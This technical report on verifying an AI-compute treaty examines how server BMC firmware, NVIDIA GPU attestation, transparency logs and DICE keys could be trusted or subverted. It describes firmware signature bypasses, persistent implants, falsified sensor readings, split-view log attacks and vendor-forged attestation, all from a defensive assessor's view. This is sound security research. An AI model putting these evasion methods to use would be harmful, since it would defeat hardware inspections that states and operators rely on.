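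This attack required administrator access to the BMC but not Supermicro's key. Ivanov's company, Binarly, got past Supermicro's first fix and found a similar flaw in other products. Supermicro acknowledged the bypass and the similar flaw in September 2025. On the X13SEM-F board, Binarly needed to change only 512 bytes of the kernel to run its own code. The board's root-of-trust feature checked only the bootloader at start-up, so the altered kernel ran every time.

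Supermicro's next fix required the table to list its own position. Binarly satisfied this on the X13SEM-F by listing only the table's first byte. Ivanov (2026), in *Have you patched?*, reports that the third round of fixes blocked the method in January 2026, over a year after the first disclosure. Supermicro had not replaced its signing keys on the boards that Binarly tested, so old signatures remain valid, and only the new layout rules prevent vulnerable versions from being reinstalled. On the X13SEM-F, the new check also runs in the BMC's ordinary operating system, where an intruder with full control might disable it.

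Binarly demonstrated these attacks on its own equipment. MITRE's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass* (2025) includes a CISA assessment that found no exploitation of the X13SEM-F flaw as of September 2025.

A host state would need this trick to falsify readings from servers in its own data centre without the help of the vendor, which can sign any image itself. The flaw also makes it harder to assign blame. An inspector who found altered code in an image that passed the signature check would have to examine the layout before accusing Supermicro of signing it.

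### Code that survives a clean-up

Reinstalling the operating system or replacing the disks doesn't change the BMC's firmware, because it is stored on a separate flash chip. In 2019, Eclypsium showed that malicious BMC firmware on a rented cloud server could remain after the server passed to the next customer. In 2021, the security company Amnpardaz found iLOBleed, an implant in HPE controllers that could erase the server's disks on command. When an administrator tried to install new firmware, iLOBleed faked the upgrade and stayed in place. An assessor should therefore confirm an update by reading the flash chip with an external programmer, as with management engines, rather than relying on the version number the BMC reports.

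Comparing only the firmware's code with a reference copy may also miss an intruder. Moore found that on about four generations of one product line, an administrator could load an unsigned settings archive that added a program to the files the BMC runs at start-up. The firmware did not change, and a reset did not remove the program. Inspectors would also have to examine the stored settings, which legitimately differ between servers.

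Some of the update checks in Moore's study were weaker than Supermicro's. One vendor's image appeared to have only a checksum, which anyone can recalculate. Another vendor's BMC read its public key from a file that an attacker could replace.

### Readings that an outside meter can check

Sensors send temperature and power readings over a bus to the BMC, which then reports them. Altered BMC code can report any number instead. Moore found that the management bus does not authenticate the parts connected to it, so a counterfeit power supply could send false values that even sound BMC code can pass on. If the BMC signs its reports, the signature proves only that they came from the BMC.

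Petrie and Aarne recommend using several independent sources of data, because someone trying to cheat would have to falsify all of them. They consider power use difficult to falsify without physical changes. Multiple readings from the same BMC count as only one source.

| BMC reading | Outside check | What the check misses |
|---|---|---|
| Power | A meter on the rack's supply cable | Which GPU used the power, and for what |
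| Temperature | Thermometers and a flow meter on the cooling pipes | The temperature of each chip |
| On or off | The same power meter | A server that is on but idle may look much like one doing light work |
| Number and type of GPUs | Opening the server, or asking each GPU to sign a reply | Parts that someone swaps in later |
| GPU use, clock speed and error logs | None directly; power gives a rough idea of activity | Most of the detail |

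A meter on each rack can reveal false idle reports that a meter for the whole hall would miss. Suppose a hall contains 1,000 servers that each draw 10 kW when busy and 3 kW when idle. If the hall's meter is accurate to 1%, its error at full load is 100 kW, enough to hide 14 busy servers falsely reported as idle. For a rack of eight servers, a 1% error is only 0.8 kW, while one busy server reported as idle would leave a gap of 7 kW. Inspectors would first have to measure normal losses in the power supplies to avoid mistaking them for cheating.

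Cooling gives a second estimate, because nearly all the electricity a server uses turns into heat. In a water-cooled rack, the heat in kilowatts is about 4.2 times the water flow in litres per second times the water's temperature rise in °C. Removing 80 kilowatts with a 10 °C rise therefore takes about 1.9 litres per second. Anyone cheating would have to falsify the electricity meter and the cooling meters consistently.

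Neither meter can distinguish an illegal training run from permitted work that uses the same power. Petrie and Aarne suggest that detailed power patterns could help identify types of work, and an existing prototype takes high-resolution power measurements for similar purposes.

### Cutting the BMC off

The usual defence is a separate management network. It requires an extra cable per server, more switches and staff to run them, and it keeps out most remote attackers. The assessor must confirm that the BMC uses it. Many boards let the BMC share the server's ordinary network port, and Moore found that a management command can switch the BMC between the dedicated and shared ports. Kerner adds that after a configuration reset or a checksum error, a BMC on a shared port may join whatever network the cable is connected to.

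A separate network also leaves open the connection between the BMC and the server's operating system. On many machines, anyone with full control of the operating system can add a BMC account or replace the BMC's firmware without a BMC password. Moore advises operators to disable this internal channel, turn off the old management protocol IPMI, and put each BMC on its own network segment so that a compromised controller cannot attack the others.

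Unplugging the management network altogether goes further, as long as the BMC cannot use the server's port instead. Staff would then have to restart failed servers and install security fixes by hand, and would lose remote temperature warnings. This is manageable for a few traffic recorders, whose designers could also leave out the BMC entirely. It would be a heavy burden for thousands of AI servers, and unplugging the network would not stop a host that cooperates with the vendor from carrying in an altered image.

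### Changing the code or the controller

OpenBMC is open-source BMC firmware that server makers and large cloud companies adapt for their own machines. An owner who builds it from source can review the code and remove functions that the data centre doesn't need. Inspectors can build the same source independently and compare the hashes. But if the chip accepts only firmware signed with the server maker's key, owners need the maker's cooperation to install their own build, and a maker that ships its own signed version of OpenBMC keeps the same power it had with proprietary firmware. The owner must also adapt the code to each board and maintain it, probably without the maker's support.

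Open code can still have serious flaws. In 2021 Google researchers found a login bypass in OpenBMC with a severity score of 10.0. In September 2026 runZero disclosed further critical flaws in OpenBMC's IPMI code in a post also titled *Lights Out* (todb, 2026). Researchers can also review closed code. Without the source code, NVIDIA's security team found 18 flaws in a widely used BMC package and built nine working attacks. Moore's project used language models to help examine 282 firmware versions from 40 vendors, which suggests that such reviews are getting easier. But the results vary by model. When eight models examined one module, two of the twelve issues on the checklist each appeared in only one model's results.

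An external root-of-trust chip can hold the BMC in reset, read its flash, and let it start only if the contents pass a check. To stop a malicious update from the vendor, the chip must compare the code with hashes that the inspecting parties have approved, because a signature check alone would accept the update. It must also check the kernel, the programs and any settings that can start a program, which the X13SEM-F's built-in feature did not. This approach requires a change to the board, a new approved hash for every update, and another chip whose firmware someone has to sign.

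The most thorough option is to replace the controller. Petrie and Aarne suggest this as part of flexHEG, their proposal for auditable hardware that checks how AI chips are used. Many newer servers carry the controller on a plug-in module that follows the DC-SCM standard. NVIDIA's NVL72, a rack with 72 GPUs, uses a slightly smaller module with the same electrical connections. An audited processor could replace the module without a new motherboard. It could also read the board's power use and possibly the GPUs' memory. The module is not critical to the GPUs' speed, so replacing it should disrupt computing less than changing the GPUs would.

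Developers would still have to reproduce the management functions each server needs, and the states would have to agree on who could update the replacement module, for example through joint signing. The module would also depend on other companies' sensors and firmware for much of its information. Petrie and Aarne warn that its readings may be easier to fake because it is not on the main data path between GPUs. They consider the network card a better place for a checking device, since traffic between servers has to pass through it.

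## NVIDIA's GPU firmware and attestation services

A server's owner may be able to replace its BMC, but the small processors that start and control a GPU are built into the chip. They run only firmware that NVIDIA has signed, and NVIDIA also operates the online services that outsiders use to check that firmware. An inspector who uses attestation to check what a GPU is running therefore depends on NVIDIA, a US company, at almost every step.

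Gu and colleagues give the most detailed public account of confidential computing on the H100, part of the first NVIDIA generation to support it. In this mode, the GPU encrypts the data it exchanges with a customer's virtual machine. NVIDIA has published little about how the mode works, so the researchers added recording code to NVIDIA's open-source driver, intercepted the calls that its closed-source software makes, and compared the results with NVIDIA's patents and talks.

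### From power-on to working firmware

Inside the GPU, the Foundation Security Processor (FSP) checks and starts the firmware. The GPU System Processor (GSP) manages the GPU and takes commands from the driver, the software through which the host computer uses the GPU. The Secure Processor (SEC2) sets up a protected area of GPU memory and appears to produce the attestation report.

1. Some boards have an external root-of-trust chip, Microchip's CEC1736, which checks the FSP's firmware.
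2. Code in the FSP's own ROM checks the same firmware, and the FSP starts.
3. The driver copies two GSP images from its installation files into the host's memory. It sends the FSP the address of the smaller image, GSP-FMC, together with a hash, a public key and a signature.
4. The FSP copies this image, verifies NVIDIA's signature and lets it run.
5. GSP-FMC copies the larger image, GSP-RM, into the GPU's memory, verifies it and starts it on the GSP.
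6. The GSP starts SEC2.

The second check on the FSP's firmware makes a voltage attack harder for an outsider, but it does not hinder NVIDIA unless the external chip also requires another party's approval.

The GSP's firmware comes with the driver, so an operator who installs a new driver to fix a bug also replaces the code that controls the GPU. Inspectors can copy and hash the signed images because they are ordinary files on the host machine's disk. But a host that cooperates with NVIDIA could install an altered driver package for one training run and then reinstall the published version.

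### The attestation chain

Each GPU has a unique secret device key in its fuses, and NVIDIA states in a signed certificate that the matching public key belongs to a genuine GPU. A program called the verifier checks the GPU's evidence. Gu and colleagues describe the process step by step.

1. During start-up, the GPU combines its fused secret with hashes of certain firmware to derive a second key pair, the attestation key. It signs a certificate for this key with the device key.
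2. The verifier collects five certificates that link the attestation key to NVIDIA. The attestation and device certificates come from the GPU, and the provisioner, model and root certificates come from the driver.
3. The verifier replaces the driver's root certificate with its own stored copy, so that a tampered driver cannot supply a false one, and checks the signatures.
4. It asks an NVIDIA service over the internet whether NVIDIA has revoked any of the certificates.
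5. It requests the attestation report and checks the signature. The report contains 64 measurement records, each with the hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. It also identifies the versions of the driver and the VBIOS, the GPU's stored start-up firmware.
6. The verifier uses these version identifiers to download signed files of reference values from another NVIDIA service, and checks those signatures too.
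7. It compares the measurements with the values that the files allow. A single mismatch fails the check. If everything matches, the customer can let the GPU accept work.

| Step | Who controls it | Can a local copy replace the online service? |
|---|---|---|
| Device key | NVIDIA, which certifies it at manufacture | The step uses no online service |
| Attestation key and report | NVIDIA's hardware and firmware in the GPU | The step uses no online service |
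| Certificate chain | NVIDIA issues it; the GPU and driver supply it | Yes, the verifier already keeps its own root |
| Revocation check | NVIDIA's status service | Only for a time, because a saved answer goes out of date |
| Reference values | NVIDIA's reference service | Yes, for versions that someone has already saved |
| Final comparison | Whoever runs the verifier | The comparison can run locally |

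Saving the reference files also protects against a targeted update. A file can allow more than one value for a measurement, so NVIDIA could in principle sign a file that accepts both the published image and an altered one, and send it only to certain inspectors. If the inspecting states each saved every file on release and compared copies, they would notice the difference.

Revocation is harder to check offline. The verifier sends NVIDIA a query for each certificate in the chain, and the device certificate is unique to one GPU, so NVIDIA could learn which GPUs someone is checking and when. It could also revoke the certificates of GPUs in a rival country's data centre, or stop responding to queries from that country. The GPUs could still compute, but inspectors' verifiers would reject them, and the host would appear to be breaking the agreement. Inspectors who use only saved responses avoid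 these risks, but they may accept a GPU whose key a thief has copied. The states could instead have NVIDIA publish a signed revocation list for all GPUs on a fixed schedule, which would not reveal individual inspections.

NVIDIA also usually puts the verifier inside the customer's virtual machine, on the host's server. This suits a customer who wants protection from a cloud company. Chinese inspectors in an American data centre would need to run the verifier on their own computer, because the customer may be the party they are inspecting.

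### What the researchers could not see

The host computer normally controls a GPU through registers, small storage locations that hold settings and status information. Confidential mode hides most of them. To find out how many remained visible, the researchers read the H100's entire 16 MB register range as about 4.2 million four-byte fields. In normal mode, 7.94% of the fields returned a nonzero value. In confidential mode, 99.78% returned zero, 0.19% returned an error, and 1,042 fields, or 0.02%, still returned a nonzero value.

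Nobody outside NVIDIA knows what most of these 1,042 fields contain, because their specifications are secret. They may hold only status information that the operator needs. The scan only read the registers, so it did not show whether the host could also change them. A field that returned zero may be hidden by the firewall or may not exist. Gu and colleagues ask NVIDIA to explain what the exposed registers do and why operators need them.

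Other parts of the system also stayed closed. The handover from the GSP to SEC2 happens inside the chip, and the researchers learned its position in the start-up order from an NVIDIA engineer's forum post. NVIDIA attributes attestation to the FSP in a talk but to SEC2 in its patents. Gu and colleagues consider this discrepancy unimportant for security, because customers have to trust both processors anyway. It matters more to a state that wants to review the code, because its reviewers would need to know which firmware produces the evidence.

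They also could not determine how the closed parts of CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running programs on its GPUs, protect customers' data on the way to the GPU. In the traffic they could observe, they found that the driver encrypts the content of its commands to the GSP but leaves the queue information readable and changeable, so a malicious host might reorder, repeat or drop commands. They reported their findings to NVIDIA.

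### Blackwell and later chips

NVIDIA's driver code suggests that SEC2 can start the GSP in Blackwell, the generation after the H100's. Previously, only the FSP did this. An assessor therefore cannot assume that newer chips start up in the same order as the H100.

Blackwell also encrypts NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs. On the H100, NVIDIA left this traffic unencrypted for speed, even when several GPUs shared a confidential job. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) measured the slowdown from confidential mode on a server with eight B200s. Well-configured models ran about 1–3% slower when answering requests, and training ran 10–13% slower, entirely because of encrypted communication between GPUs. A treaty that required confidential mode for all training would therefore slow each side's training by roughly a tenth on such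 servers. The study did not test whether the protections work.

Confidential mode may also hide useful detail from inspectors. According to Asad and Grunseid, NVIDIA's profiling tools stop tracing GPU activity in this mode, and some fine-grained timers become unreliable. NVIDIA designed these restrictions to prevent leaks, but an inspector might want the same data to tell a training run from permitted work.

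NVIDIA and the processor makers are also building encryption into the connection between CPU and GPU, to replace the H100's software encryption. As of driver version 590, neither the H100's generation nor its successor, Blackwell, supported it. In January 2026, NVIDIA announced that confidential mode on Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, would cover a whole rack of 72 GPUs and their CPUs. These changes give the data centre's operator fewer places to interfere, but NVIDIA still signs the firmware and issues the certificates.

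### Fleet Intelligence

An attestation report describes a GPU's firmware but not its location. Fleet Intelligence, which NVIDIA announced in December 2025, can help verify both. A software agent on the customer's servers collects data such as power use, workload, temperatures, errors and software configuration, and sends them to a service hosted by NVIDIA. Customers can view all their GPUs, monitor their health and check their integrity cryptographically, as Martin (2026) explains in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. The service also combines server data with message travel times to assess whether chips are at authorised sites, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

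NVIDIA has published the agent's source code, so customers can build the agent themselves and confirm what it sends. But they cannot read the GPU firmware that supplies many of the agent's readings, or see how NVIDIA's service infers location from the data.

On 30 November 2026 NVIDIA announced that "neocloud" providers outside the United States would have to use the tool to verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the US export-control agency. Neoclouds are newer companies that mainly rent out GPUs. According to TechPowerUp, the tool had been largely optional until then. It already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, a small share of the millions that NVIDIA has sold. NVIDIA will also continue to visit customers' sites after delivery to confirm that the chips are still there.

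Customers have a reason to cooperate even without this requirement. An executive at a US server company with a base in Malaysia told Martin that the company would install the tool if that helped its customers get approval for GPUs.

Fleet Intelligence would be one-sided as a treaty check. The new requirement does not apply to American data centres, so it would give Chinese inspectors no evidence about them. China would also have to let its GPUs report to NVIDIA, a company under US law that China's internet regulator has already questioned about backdoors in the H20 chip. NVIDIA also announced a global intelligence team, staffed by people with government experience, to work with the US intelligence and national security community, which may add to this distrust. The team is an understandable response to smuggling, but China would have to consider it when deciding whether to rely on NVIDIA's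 signing key.

### Foster's account of what NVIDIA said

Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) relays an interview with Representative Bill Foster that MIT Technology Review published on 12 November. Foster, an Illinois Democrat, former physicist and co-sponsor of the Chip Security Act, recalled that NVIDIA's representatives "never put anything in writing", but that when technical safeguards came up, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this".

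NVIDIA had been much more reserved in public. HotHardware's *US Bill Aims To Crack Down On Smuggling NVIDIA's AI Chips* quotes a comment the company once made about second-hand Jetson computers, saying that it "cannot track products after they are sold". In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

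NVIDIA did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked it to confirm Foster's account. In October the magazine had asked whether Fleet Intelligence could help prevent smuggling. NVIDIA did not answer directly but said that governments and journalists had found only insignificant diversion of its controlled products, "a drop in the bucket" compared with the computing power China already has.

The account comes from one politician who supports the bill, and no document backs it up. It is still plausible, because NVIDIA had already confirmed to Reuters in 2025 that Fleet Intelligence could indicate which country a chip was in, and 18 days after the interview it made the tool compulsory for some customers. The Center for AI Safety, an advocacy group that supports the bill, argues that a software update could add location checks accurate to about 50 miles. It says this would not be a backdoor,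 because the software would be transparent and under the owner's control. That argument applies to the software NVIDIA publishes, but a rival state would also have to consider what other software NVIDIA could sign later.

Foster plans a stricter bill that would require a licence to operate advanced GPUs, and would require that the licence be checked before a chip could connect. If the check ran in the GPU's firmware, it would depend on NVIDIA's signing key, as Petrie's licensing design does.

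### Identifying a GPU by its timing

Inspectors can learn some things about a GPU without an NVIDIA key by timing its memory reads. A GPU contains dozens or hundreds of computing units, each at a slightly different distance from each part of the memory. In *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, Alpay and Alpay (2026) measured how many clock cycles each unit needed to read from different memory regions on five rented GPUs, and used the resulting table of delays as a fingerprint.

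The fingerprint was very stable, with a typical unit's delay varying by 0.09 cycles during six hours at full load on an RTX 5090. A simple classifier also assigned all 358 computing units from two GPUs to the correct chip, but the GPUs were different products, an RTX 5090 with 170 units and an RTX PRO 6000 with 188. Alpay and Alpay did not test whether the method can separate two chips of the same model, and instead cite earlier research. This gap matters for a treaty because a data centre may contain thousands of identical GPUs, and a host could swap one for another.

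Timing also reveals the type of chip, which would make it hard for a host to pass off a V100 as a B200. An older V100 showed a single block of memory, while the 132 units of an H200 split into two equal groups. The B200 has two joined pieces of silicon with 74 units each, and reading across the join took 308 cycles instead of 278.

To check location, inspectors send messages from computers at known places and time the replies. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light *c*, so if a reply takes time *t*, the GPU can be no farther away than

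*r* = ½ · *t* · ⅔ · *c*.

A reply after 0.79 milliseconds puts the GPU within 79 km of the measuring point. Using 168 measuring points around the world, Alpay and Alpay placed the B200 within 44 km of its claimed data centre and ruled out all 11 false locations they tried. The results were much worse with fewer points. An earlier test of a machine in Sofia could not rule out Reykjavik from the timings alone.

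A host can delay replies but cannot make them arrive sooner than physics allows, so a quick reply is good evidence that something is nearby. A slow reply proves little, since each extra millisecond adds about 100 km to the possible distance. A smuggler could place a relay at the approved site to answer quickly, and Alpay and Alpay rely on the fingerprint to prevent this. But because the fingerprint is a table of numbers rather than a secret key, a host that had recorded it could have the relay return the same numbers with small random changes, unless inspectors controlled the machine that ran the program.

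The measurements also depend on NVIDIA's code, even though they need no NVIDIA signature. The program reads the GPU's clock and the numbers of its computing units, and altered firmware might falsify both. Alpay and Alpay state that their method does not prove firmware integrity, and that a host can defeat it by refusing to run the program or cutting the power. The method is better suited to detecting dishonesty by a reseller than by NVIDIA.

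### Checks that would rest on NVIDIA alone

The table compares what NVIDIA's services can prove with what inspectors could establish without its keys.

| Treaty question | Evidence from NVIDIA | Evidence that needs no NVIDIA key |
|---|---|---|
| How many GPUs are there? | Certificates, one per GPU | Counting them by hand |
| Which model is it? | Certificate chain | Inspection of the board, memory timing |
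| Where is it? | Fleet Intelligence | A visit, or network timing |
| Is it busy? | Readings through the driver | Power and cooling meters |
| Which firmware is it running? | Attestation report and reference values | None that proves what the GPU loaded |
| Is confidential mode on? | Attestation report | A register scan gives a hint, but NVIDIA's design produces the result |
| Does a limit in the firmware work? | NVIDIA's assurance and the firmware's hash | Tests, which may miss a hidden exception |
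| Has someone stolen the GPU's key? | Revocation service | None |

Inspectors must therefore rely almost entirely on NVIDIA to answer questions about the firmware, but not about the number, model and location of GPUs. They also rely on NVIDIA for each GPU's identity. NVIDIA could certify a key that belongs to no GPU and give it to a program on an ordinary computer, which could then sign whatever report the host wanted. Inspectors could stop a host from inventing GPUs this way by using their own equipment to match each certificate to a physical GPU when the GPU is installed, but this check would not reveal what NVIDIA's firmware does on the real ones.

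An agreement that relies on counts, visits and outside meters could be less vulnerable to a dishonest NVIDIA than one that relies on limits built into GPU firmware, but it would also be less precise. To learn which model a data centre is training, inspectors would need records from the GPUs' firmware or from a separate device on the network, such as the traffic recorder.

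## What attestation shows about vendor-signed firmware

The traffic recorder in the American data centre has the same weakness as Nvidia's GPUs, because the company that signs its firmware also supplies the evidence that the firmware is genuine. A passed check proves different things depending on which part of this process the vendor has corrupted.

### The verifier's rule

The verifier, a program on the inspectors' computer, sends the recorder a random number *n* so that nobody can reply with an old report. The recorder returns the hash *m* of its firmware and a signature *s*. If *R* is the set of reference values, the verifier accepts the report only if:

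1. *s* is a valid signature on *m* and *n*, made with a key whose certificates chain to the vendor's root key, and
2. *m* ∈ *R*.

The vendor controls both conditions, because it decides which keys to certify and usually supplies *R*. According to *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026), attestation changes what must be trusted but does not remove the need for trust.

Researchers usually leave this problem out of scope. *TrustMee* (2026), a system for checking attestation reports, assumes that the hardware cannot sign false measurements. *Attestable Audit* (2026) treats the supplier of the reference values as an attacker but still trusts the chip vendor's keys. These assumptions are reasonable when one company writes the software and another makes the chip, but the recorder's vendor does both.

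Suppose version 7 of the recorder's firmware has the hash a3f1 (a real SHA-384 hash has 96 hexadecimal digits) and the inspectors approved it in January. A malicious version 8 has the hash 5c0e. The table shows the results of four attacks when the firmware is checked against the vendor's current list, {a3f1, 5c0e}, and against the inspectors' list from January, {a3f1}.

| Attack | Code that runs | Hash in the report | Vendor's list | January list |
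|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 7 contains a hidden function | a3f1 | a3f1 | Accept | Accept |
| The vendor openly approves malicious version 8 | 5c0e | 5c0e | Accept | Reject |
| Version 8 runs, but the device reports version 7 | 5c0e | a3f1 | Accept | Accept |
| A computer program imitates a recorder, using a key that the vendor certified | None | a3f1 | Accept | Accept |

### A hidden function in a known release

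If version 7 has contained a hidden function from the start, an accurate recorder reports the hash a3f1, and the inspectors accept it because the hash is correct and the signature is valid.

Hallyburton and Pajic (2026), in *Anywhere, Any-Stymie*, demonstrated how such a function can stay inactive until it receives a signal. With technical support from the manufacturer, they added dormant code to a lidar, a laser sensor that autonomous vehicles use to detect obstacles. The code became active when the sensor detected a particular pattern of light, which they could send from 300 feet away. The code then hid an obstacle from a vehicle, and the vehicle drove into the obstacle.

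A traffic recorder could have a similar trigger because it reads data that its host chooses. Even if the recorder had no internet connection, the host could make it stop recording by sending a particular sequence of packets, and the recorder's firmware hash would stay the same.

The remedy is to review the source code and confirm, with a reproducible build, that the image came from it. Reviewers can then use attestation to check whether a device has loaded the code they read.

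### A malicious release on the vendor's list

The vendor can also sign version 8 and add 5c0e to its list. Inspectors who download that list before each visit will accept the new version. If they keep their own list instead, version 8 will fail until they have reviewed it, but genuine security fixes will also have to wait for review.

A processor vendor can target a particular victim by signing a special firmware image for one site, or by giving everyone an image with a hidden list of targets, as the ASUS attackers did. *Double Blind Evals* (2026), a paper on confidential audits of AI models, argues that the closed firmware in AMD and Intel processors offers no way to do this because it is identical for every user. That is true for a data centre's operator, who cannot sign firmware, but not for the vendor.

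The paper also notes that these processors tie the key that signs a report to the firmware's security version, so a verifier can reject versions that are too old. This protects against known flaws, but a vendor could give a malicious image the same version number as the genuine one. The verifier could not tell the two images apart unless the report also included the firmware's hash.

### Public logs of every release

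A transparency log is a public list whose operator can add entries but cannot change or remove them without detection. If inspectors reject any release that is missing from the log, the vendor cannot secretly supply version 8 to one data centre. The vendor could still log version 8, but reviewers everywhere would see the entry and could demand the image. *Named policies for Sigsum* (Rudberg, 2026) describes an open-source system whose verifiers reject any signature that has not been logged.

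Logs store their entries in a Merkle tree, in which each hash covers the two below it. Suppose a log contains versions 5 to 8, with the hashes 1b9c, 77e0, a3f1 and 5c0e. Slightly simplified, its operator calculates:

H(1b9c ‖ 77e0) = c402

H(a3f1 ‖ 5c0e) = 08bd

H(c402 ‖ 08bd) = e96a

The operator signs and publishes the last value, called the root. To prove that the log contains version 8, it supplies a3f1 and c402. Anyone who has 5c0e can use them to recalculate e96a. A similar proof shows that a newer root still covers all the earlier entries. The proofs stay short as the log grows. According to Google's *log details*, the company's log of Android apps had 1,797,152 entries when Google archived it in 2026. Proving that an entry is in that log takes at most 21 hashes, or 672 bytes.

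These proofs do not stop the operator from keeping two logs. The vendor could show the recorder a log that contains 5c0e and show reviewers one that does not. Each log would pass every test by itself, so the recorder would accept the update and the reviewers would not know there was an image to ask for. Researchers call this a split-view attack.

Comparing roots exposes the attack only if the vendor cannot alter the messages. *Fortress* (2026) describes how the check becomes circular when users compare their copies through the server they are trying to audit. Inspectors could avoid this by writing down the recorder's root during a visit and comparing it at home with the public one.

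Logs can also use witnesses, independent parties that sign a root only if it is consistent with every root they have signed before. Under the specification *tlog cosignature*, users can require signatures from a minimum number of witnesses before they trust a log. If there are *n* witnesses and the recorder requires *k* signatures, at least 2*k* − *n* witnesses would have to sign both versions of a split log. With 15 witnesses and a minimum of ten signatures, at least five witnesses would have to be dishonest.

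The number of independent organisations matters more than the number of machines. transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* reports that custodians hold 15 dedicated witness devices, but a single team, TrustFabric, backs the whole network. China would need only one witness it trusted, as long as the recorder rejected any root that witness had not signed. Witnesses do not examine the entries, so someone else has to review the firmware.

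### Logs in use in 2026

Google has logged the official system images of its Pixel phones since October 2021, according to The Hacker News' *android apps get public verification* (2026). It has also promised to log every production version of its own Android apps released after 1 May 2026. Google's *Evolving Verifiable Trust* explains that a signature shows where a file came from, while a log entry shows that Google meant to release it. A one-off version made by a thief or a dishonest employee would have a valid signature but no log entry.

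A verification device would need a stricter system than Google's log for Pixel phones. Each entry in that log contains a build's name and a hash of its image, according to Google's *Pixel Binary Transparency*. A treaty would also have to make the vendor deposit the image itself, because reviewers cannot learn what code does from its hash. In the basic check on Google's *Pixel Binary Transparency Technical Details Page*, the owner reads the hash from the phone, so firmware designed to defeat the check could return a logged hash instead of the real one.

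Apple enforces its log automatically for Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle AI requests too demanding for a phone. 9to5Mac quotes Apple's promise that users' devices will send data only to servers that attest to running publicly listed software. Apple also publishes the software images for inspection. The flyingpenguin blog post *Apple WWDC Announces Privacy Leap Off a Cliff* objects that there is no reproducible build, so outsiders cannot confirm that the published source matches what the servers run.

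Protection against split views, in which a log's operator shows different people conflicting versions of the log, is less mature than logging itself. Apple forbids split views in the web-certificate logs it trusts, but someone still has to detect violations. In 2026 transparency.dev listed running test witnesses, but its production witness was still in preparation.

### Reference values that both states create

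A log shows what the vendor has released, but the states still have to agree on which hashes to accept. Baker and colleagues suggest that the two states create these reference values together. They would run an approved start-up on software that imitates the chip, inside a system that keeps private code secret, such as confidential computing, and record the resulting hashes.

Emulation is useful because a report may not contain a plain hash of each file. A device can instead combine the hash of each new piece with a running result, such as *m*₂ = H(*m*₁ ‖ H(next piece)), so the final value depends on every piece and the order in which they load. With emulation, the states could obtain this value without relying on the vendor's list, so the vendor could no longer add 5c0e on its own. The host would also not have to show its private code to the inspectors.

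The main weakness is that the protected system's maker must also be trustworthy. If the states ran the emulation on an AMD or Intel processor, China would still depend on a US vendor, for the attestation instead of the list. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that such technology is secure only if the verifier has other reasons to trust the hardware and software beneath it. Their report also describes small computing clusters for which the inspecting state supplies the hardware and the host controls what information leaves. Such a cluster would be a better place to create reference values for secret code.

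The emulator also has to imitate the chip accurately. The states could compare its results with those of several real chips, which should reveal mistakes in the emulator. But matching results would not prove that the chips were running the expected firmware, since a malicious chip could produce the correct hash while running something else. The emulation also would not reveal a hidden function in version 7, because both states would correctly calculate a3f1.

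The proposal therefore works well against unilateral changes to the vendor's list, but not against the other attacks. It is most useful for AI chips that run private code. For a traffic recorder with published firmware, each state could calculate the reference values on its own computers and compare the results.

### Keys that change with the firmware

Reviewed code and an agreed list are of little use if one firmware version can report the hash of another. A device whose signing key never changes is particularly vulnerable. *Insecure Until Proven Updated* (2019) found this weakness in AMD's early system for encrypting virtual machines. The chip's key stayed valid for the processor's lifetime, whatever firmware it ran, so customers could not verify that an operator had installed a security fix.

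The Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE), the design behind Caliptra's changing keys, ties the key to the code. The engine runs before any firmware and has sole access to a device secret, a random number unique to the chip. Trusted Computing Group's *Hardware Requirements for a Device Identifier Composition Engine* (2024) allows this calculation:

*C* = HMAC(device secret, H(first firmware stage)),

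where HMAC is a function that mixes a secret key with a message and cannot feasibly be reversed. Suppose the device secret is 4b92.

1. When version 7 starts, the engine calculates HMAC(4b92, a3f1) = d07e.
2. It blocks access to 4b92 until the next restart, then passes d07e to the firmware.
3. The chip derives a signing key from d07e.
4. If version 8 starts instead, the engine calculates HMAC(4b92, 5c0e) = 162c, which produces a different signing key.

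Version 8 cannot sign as version 7, because it never receives d07e or 4b92. Inspectors who recorded version 7's public key would notice the change.

Later stages repeat the process. In Google's *Open Profile for DICE*, each stage calculates the next secret from its own secret and a hash of the next stage's code and settings. If a stage is altered to misreport the code after it, its own hash changes, and the stage before it will have measured that change. A false measurement can go undetected only if it originates in a release that the inspectors have already approved or in the engine itself, which nothing measures.

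### How the vendor could still produce a false report

A dishonest engine could calculate HMAC(4b92, a3f1) and then start version 8. The vendor might be able to make an engine dishonest after it leaves the factory, because the Trusted Computing Group's standard permits engines that their manufacturer can update. The standard excludes these updates from the measurement and recommends that they leave *C* unchanged. An assessor should therefore insist on an engine in ROM and check it on randomly chosen chips. Baker and colleagues suggest physically scanning the memory that holds the firmware, ideally only the part with the first start-up code, to keep the task manageable.

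A vendor that knows the device secret can calculate HMAC(4b92, a3f1) on an ordinary computer, derive version 7's signing key and sign any report it likes, without altering the device's engine. Under the standard, a manufacturer may know the secret, depending on how the secret gets into the chip. In one method in Google's profile, the manufacturer generates the secret elsewhere, programs it into the chip and destroys its own copy. Inspectors could not confirm that it had destroyed every copy. In another method, the chip combines its own random number with one from the factory and releases only the public key. This is safer, as long as the chip's random numbers are unpredictable.

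Approved firmware can also leak its attestation key. *A TOCTOU Attack on DICE Attestation* (2022) analyses a version of DICE in which the device's main program receives the key so that it can answer attestation requests. An attacker who takes over that program can copy the key and keep using it after changing the firmware. Baker and colleagues mention a hardware counter as a possible safeguard, which would advance whenever the device runs without properly signed firmware. Against a dishonest vendor, the counter would instead have to advance whenever the firmware's hash isn't an approved one, because the malicious image would also be properly signed.

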